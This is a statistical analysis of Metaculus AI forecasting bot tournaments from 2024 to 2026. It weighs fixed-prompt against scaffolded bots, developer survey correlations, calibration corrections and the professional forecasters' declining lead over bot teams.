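The fixed-prompt bots generally search the web once, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times, and submit an aggregate of the answers. Metaculus tried to beat this same prompt with its optimizer. It has made only minor changes to the prompt since 2024, mostly to handle new question types. Metaculus does not change its bots during a season, whereas outside developers can change their prompts and models at any time.

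### What the fixed-prompt bots showed

For a year, almost no tuned bot did better than the bot that ran a simple, fixed prompt on a new model. The table shows the rank of the best fixed-prompt bot each season, based on Metaculus' report on the second quarter of 2025 and its *FutureEval Spring Results*.

| Season | Best fixed-prompt bot |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 4th of 55 (GPT-4o) |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 6th of 44 (o1-preview) |
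| First quarter 2025 | 1st of 45 (o1) |
| Second quarter 2025 | 2nd of 96 (o3) |
| Fall 2025 | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 (GPT-5.1) |

After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus compared outside bots with the fixed-prompt bot that used the same model, and found few that did better. The winner, Panshul42, scored 5,899 points and the fixed-prompt o3 bot scored 5,131, a difference well within the noise. The clearest exception was TomL2bot, built by a former Metaculus employee who had written the original prompts. It averaged 9.5 points per question with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the fixed-prompt bot with that model averaged 4.6. If the two bots' scores correlate at 0.5, that lead is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence because this was the most striking of several comparisons.

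Most outside developers had avoided o3 because of its cost, so its second place partly reflects a better model and doesn't show that scaffolds were useless.

The best fixed-prompt bot then dropped out of the top ten. Metaculus takes this as a sign that models have become better at using elaborate scaffolds. Outside developers may also have done better because they used newer models. Nine of the ten best outside developers who answered a survey about the Spring 2026 season used GPT-5.4, while none of the 12 best fixed-prompt bots did.

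The plain o3 bot's results help separate the two explanations. The bot came second in mid-2025 but finished outside the top 20 in Spring 2026. Yet only three other fixed-prompt bots beat it that spring, and the best of them, which used GPT-5.1, scored just 2.9 points more per question. The difference between two bots' peer scores on the same questions barely depends on who else enters, so the 2.9 points estimate how much the newer model added under the plain prompt.

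That season's winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points. The plain GPT-5.1 bot averaged at most 12.7, because its total was below the tenth-placed bot's 3,750 points. The winner therefore led it by at least 6 points. Newer models alone could explain this lead only if the improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 was at least twice as large as the improvement from o3 to GPT-5.1. That is possible, given the noise in both figures, but better scaffolds probably contributed.

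Metaculus also used the fixed-prompt bots to test individual parts of a scaffold. In Spring 2026, eleven bots ran DeepSeek-R1 with different search set-ups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with 3.5 points per question and AskNews scored 3.2, with intervals of several points around both. Metaculus reports that a different search provider won in each of three seasons, so a developer who switched to the previous season's winner would have been acting on noise.

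Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight did better at higher effort. If effort made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 times, but the comparisons aren't independent because they share questions. A year earlier, o3 had done worse at high effort, so the benefit may not extend to every model.

### The nine-month estimate

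Metaculus reports that the top five scaffolded bots in Fall 2025 beat a plain GPT-5 baseline by 5 to 11 peer points per question. It estimates that new models improve by about 0.9 points a month under a fixed prompt, and concludes that good scaffolding improves scores about as much as nine months of model progress.

The monthly rate roughly matches one derived from another Metaculus figure. Metaculus puts GPT-5.1 about 16 points ahead of GPT-4o, and OpenAI released the two models 18 months apart, which gives 16/18 = 0.89 points a month. At the original rate, a lead of 5 points equals 5.6 months, a lead of 11 points equals 12.2 months, and the midpoint of 8 points equals 8.9 months.

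But Metaculus picked the five bots after the season because they had scored best, so their leads include some luck. In Spring 2026, the top ten bots' 95% intervals averaged about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. With Fall 2025's roughly 350 questions, the standard error would be about 2.0 points.

The top five of 39 draws from a normal distribution average 1.58 standard deviations above the mean. If the five were the best of 39 equally good bots (39 is the number whose makers answered the Fall survey), luck alone would put them an average of 1.58 × 2.0 = 3.2 points above the mean of all 39.

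They were almost certainly not equally good, which reduces the role of luck, because real ability then decides more of the ranking. If their true averages have a standard deviation of 4 points, the luck in the top five's scores falls to

1.58 × 2.0² / √(2.0² + 4²) = 1.4 points.

Subtracting the selection effect of 1.4 to 3.2 points from the midpoint leaves 4.8 to 6.6 points, or about five to seven months.

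Other problems could matter more. All five leads use the same baseline, so if the plain GPT-5 bot had an unlucky season, every lead is too large. Models improve by 0.9 points a month, so a standard error of 2 points is more than two months of progress. The developers could also switch to newer models during the season, which would add each month's improvement to a lead that Metaculus attributes to scaffolding.

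The monthly rate is uncertain too. The plain o3 and GPT-5.1 bots differ by 2.9 points, and the models were released seven months apart, which gives 0.4 points a month. At that rate, a lead of 8 points would equal 20 months. But the interval around the 2.9 points is nearly ±4, so the data are also consistent with 0.9 points a month, which would make the same lead equal about nine months. "Nine months" is best read as a rough sign that the gain is substantial.

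Some of that gain also came from using more computing. Prize winners in Fall 2025 made a median of about 28 model calls per question, compared with seven for non-winners. Running the plain bot 25 times instead of five would show how much of the lead comes from the extra computing.

### Thirty-nine bot makers and the season after

The developers' accounts might show which changes produced the gain. After the Fall 2025 season, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, 86% aggregated several forecasts. Winners also used more research sources, with an average of 1.75 compared with 1.00 for the others.

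Among the winners, the practice most strongly associated with a high score was capping, which means never submitting a probability outside set limits. Capping might help because reducing a 99% forecast to 95% lowers the score by about 4 points when the forecast is right but raises it by about 161 points when it is wrong. The cap therefore raises the total score if more than one in 40 of the bot's 99% forecasts are wrong, which can easily happen if the bot misreads questions or treats an open question as already settled.

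The survey result is fragile for the same reason, since a few large misses determine whether capping looks good in any one season. Metaculus's percentages imply that seven of the top 15 winners capped their forecasts, compared with four of the other 14. If two more in the lower group had capped theirs, the gap would have nearly closed.

Testing many practices on so few answers also makes false discoveries more likely. Metaculus examined 33 features in its next survey. If 33 independent features all had no effect, the strongest correlation would still typically be about 0.37 among 39 bots and about 0.42 among 29 winners. At least one feature would pass the usual 5% test 82% of the time. Telling which correlations are real requires data from a new season.

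Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* provides that check for Spring 2026, covering up to 42 bots that answered at least 100 questions. None of the 33 features was significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Practice | Correlation with score, Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping probabilities | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
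| Calculating base rates | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
| Testing against the community prediction | −0.32 (winners only) | +0.17 |
| Development time | +0.08 | +0.32 |

Every large correlation shrank or changed sign, and the one near zero grew, a pattern typical of selection on noise. The comparison isn't exact, because several Fall figures cover only prize winners and the one for research sources uses the total score, which rewards bots that answered more questions. For capping, the drop is about twice its standard error, so a different sample of bots probably doesn't explain it alone. Metaculus had singled out capping because its correlation was the highest, so some drop was to be expected.

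Looking up similar questions came closest to being confirmed. In the fall, about a third of winners and none of the non-winners had their bots look for similar questions that had already resolved. In the spring, checking similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets correlated with the score at 0.34 (p = 0.03, or p = 0.32 after correction). But these are different practices, and the second can partly mean using other people's forecasts.

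The effect of development time on bot performance is unclear. The two had a correlation of 0.20 in a survey of 19 bot makers in mid-2025, 0.08 in the fall and 0.32 in the spring. In the fall, the makers of the top ten bots spent from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work, but everyone who reported more than 80 hours won a prize. More time may help up to a point, or people with promising bots may keep working on them.

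The survey also covers how developers tuned their bots. Metaculus recommends backtests that strictly exclude later information and points to successful bots whose developers used them, but it concedes that developers who don't backtest have stayed competitive. In the spring, a bot's score had a correlation of only 0.11 with testing on past questions, −0.07 with using MiniBench to guide the design, and 0.04 with letting a language model run its own experiments. With 37 to 40 answers, each correlation is uncertain by about ±0.3, so backtesting could still be moderately useful.

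Uneven survey response may distort all these results. Prize winners had to respond, but responding was optional for everyone else, and the Spring analysis includes only 48 of the 180 scored bots. A practice that helped weak bots become average ones could therefore go unnoticed.

### A correction fitted to two seasons

Metaculus also tested one kind of tuning by fitting Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. This improved the average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus reports p-values below 0.001 for both.

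These p-values make it unlikely that the improvement on those forecasts was luck, but they don't show that the same correction would work in the next season. Metaculus does not appear to have fitted the correction on one season and scored it on a later one. AIA Forecaster kept about half its gain from Platt scaling when the correction was fitted on other questions. At the same rate, Metaculus's gain would fall to 0.008.

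The greatest risk is that the share of questions that resolve Yes changes. It was 20% in the second quarter of 2025 and 33% in Spring 2026. If a bot answered 30% to every yes-or-no question, a correction fitted to the earlier season would lower its forecasts to 20%. That would improve its Brier score by 0.010 in that season but worsen it by 0.016 in Spring 2026. Real bots distinguish between questions, but a correction that shifts all their forecasts towards No can fail in the same way.

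Bot makers have had mixed results with such corrections. In the Spring survey, bots that used code to push forecasts away from 50% tended to score lower (r = −0.30, uncorrected p = 0.055). Platt scaling can also pull forecasts towards 50%, so this result doesn't test it. One developer quoted in *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026* rescaled the probabilities on multiple-choice questions and the width of numeric forecasts, then abandoned both changes because calibration seemed to get worse.

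Metaculus could settle the matter with data it already has, by applying the 2025 correction unchanged to the forecasts from Spring 2026.

### The professionals' lead

In most seasons, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on Metaculus, answer about 100 of the tournament's questions. They have two or three days for each one and can read each other's forecasts and comments, which the bots cannot see.

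Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of ten bots. It picks the ten bots that rank highest on the questions the professionals did not get. On yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the median of the ten bots' forecasts. Metaculus then scores the team on the professionals' questions. Choosing and scoring the bots on different questions avoids the selection effect in the nine-month estimate.

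The score works like a peer score with only these two teams forecasting the question. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 70% and the bots gave it 60%, the professionals lead by 15 points. The table shows the professionals' average lead. The Summer 2026 interval is calculated from the published p-value.

| Season | Professionals' lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
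| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.03 | 11.41 to 28.63 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.37 to 4.87 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 6.6 |

For Summer 2026, Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The professionals would have needed a true lead of about 9 points for an 80% chance of a significant result. The change since spring is also far from statistically significant (p = 0.784).

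The professionals' lead fell from 20 points to 1.25, a drop much too large to be noise. At 0.9 points a month, better models would account for about 9 of the 19 points over the ten months between the two seasons. Multiple-choice questions, on which the bots had done worst, became less common, but applying the spring mix of question types to the earlier scores reduces the professionals' lead by only 1.3 points. Better scaffolds may explain much of the rest, but the interval around the drop is about ±9 points, and model progress alone would nearly account for a drop at the low end of that interval.

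In mid-2025, three of the bot team's ten members were fixed-prompt bots, and the plain o3 bot was the best individual bot on the professionals' questions. In Spring 2026, the team had no fixed-prompt bots. These results are consistent with scaffolds having become more valuable, but they don't show by how much, because each new team had both newer models and newer scaffolds.

Combining forecasts also helped the bots. The top bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.5 points in the spring, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Adding weak bots undid the benefit. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points in Summer 2026.

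### What a live season can miss

Outcomes can't leak in these tournaments, which removes the main problem with backtests. The short answering window also leaves bots little time to copy other forecasters. However, a live score can still be a misleading measure of skill.

If all 173 bots in Spring 2026 had been equally good, luck alone would have given the best of them an average of about 6 points. The actual top ten averaged 13 to 19, so most of their lead over the field was not due to luck. The order among them was not clear, because first and tenth were only 5 points apart.

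The plain GPT-4o bot came 4th of 55 in its first season, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Metaculus made small changes to the bot's prompt and search, and OpenAI updated the model, but most of the decline probably came from stronger competitors. A tuned bot whose peer score holds steady from one season to the next may therefore have improved. To measure its progress, the developer has to compare it with a fixed bot in both seasons.

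Developers can exploit flaws in a live test too. Some numeric questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, allowed any value in a range even though only whole numbers were possible. Bots could put all their probability on the whole numbers, which raised their scores without improving their forecasts. Professionals, who draw their forecasts on a screen, could not easily do the same. When Metaculus finds such a question, it converts it to a format that prevents this.

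The seasons resemble each other, so developers can tune a bot on one and compete in the next. One developer noticed that their bot had done badly in early 2025 on yes-or-no questions where it forecast more than 50%. The bot skipped all such questions the next season, and rivals gained points by answering them. The developer also switched off multiple-choice questions after two poor weeks with a new model, and later thought this was also a mistake.

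Another entrant changed the mix of models based on the questions that resolved first, and reported that this hadn't worked. Those questions are few, and the ones with a deadline resolve early only when the answer is Yes, so they favour models that lean towards Yes.

Metaculus reports that Panshul42's developer mostly improved the bot by reading its reasoning and using his own judgement, and occasionally compared its forecasts with the community prediction on about 35 questions. That is too few questions to detect small improvements, but reading the reasoning can reveal clear errors whatever the score. Among the bot makers in the spring survey, careful manual review had no correlation with score, so one winner's success isn't much evidence for the method.

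### Bots that stayed near the top

If a high rank were mostly luck, the leaders on one set of questions should do no better than average on another. In Spring 2026, six of the ten bots that Metaculus chose based on questions outside the professionals' set were also among the ten best on the professionals' questions. If the rankings of the 173 bots were random, the two top tens would have 0.6 bots in common on average. Both rankings use total scores, so regular participation accounts for some of the overlap.

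Some bots have also placed well in more than one season. Seven of the ten bots in the mid-2025 team came from outside developers, and three of those seven, pgodzinai, manticAI and CumulativeBot, were in the team again in Spring 2026. If Metaculus had drawn the Spring 2026 team at random from that season's 111 outside bots, the chance of three or more of the seven returning would have been only about 2%. Nostreambot, whose code is public, finished 9th in the fall and 11th in the spring.

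Several of these bots also do well against people. The bots laertes and manticAI, both members of the spring bot team, were first and fifth in the Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026, according to the leaderboard that de Neufville published. Preseen, a company that de Neufville works with, came third in the previous Cup, and its two bots were second and fifth in the spring bot tournament.

However, developers replace models and rewrite scaffolds between seasons, so a name that stays near the top doesn't refer to one unchanged system. The record shows that some developers repeatedly build good bots, but not whether a particular change would keep its value. One of the few live tests of that involved the optimized GPT-4.1 prompt, which lost to its control.

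The overlap between rankings rules out selection on noise (d) as the main reason the best bots lead, although such selection probably inflated the nine-month estimate and explains most of the survey's correlations. Outcomes could not have leaked (c) here, and the trick with whole numbers can explain only part of a lead. The scaffolded bots' advantage over the plain ones therefore probably includes real skill (a), along with the benefits of newer models and more computing. Some of that skill may be limited to the kind of questions the tournaments use (b), since every season has similar ones that resolve within months.
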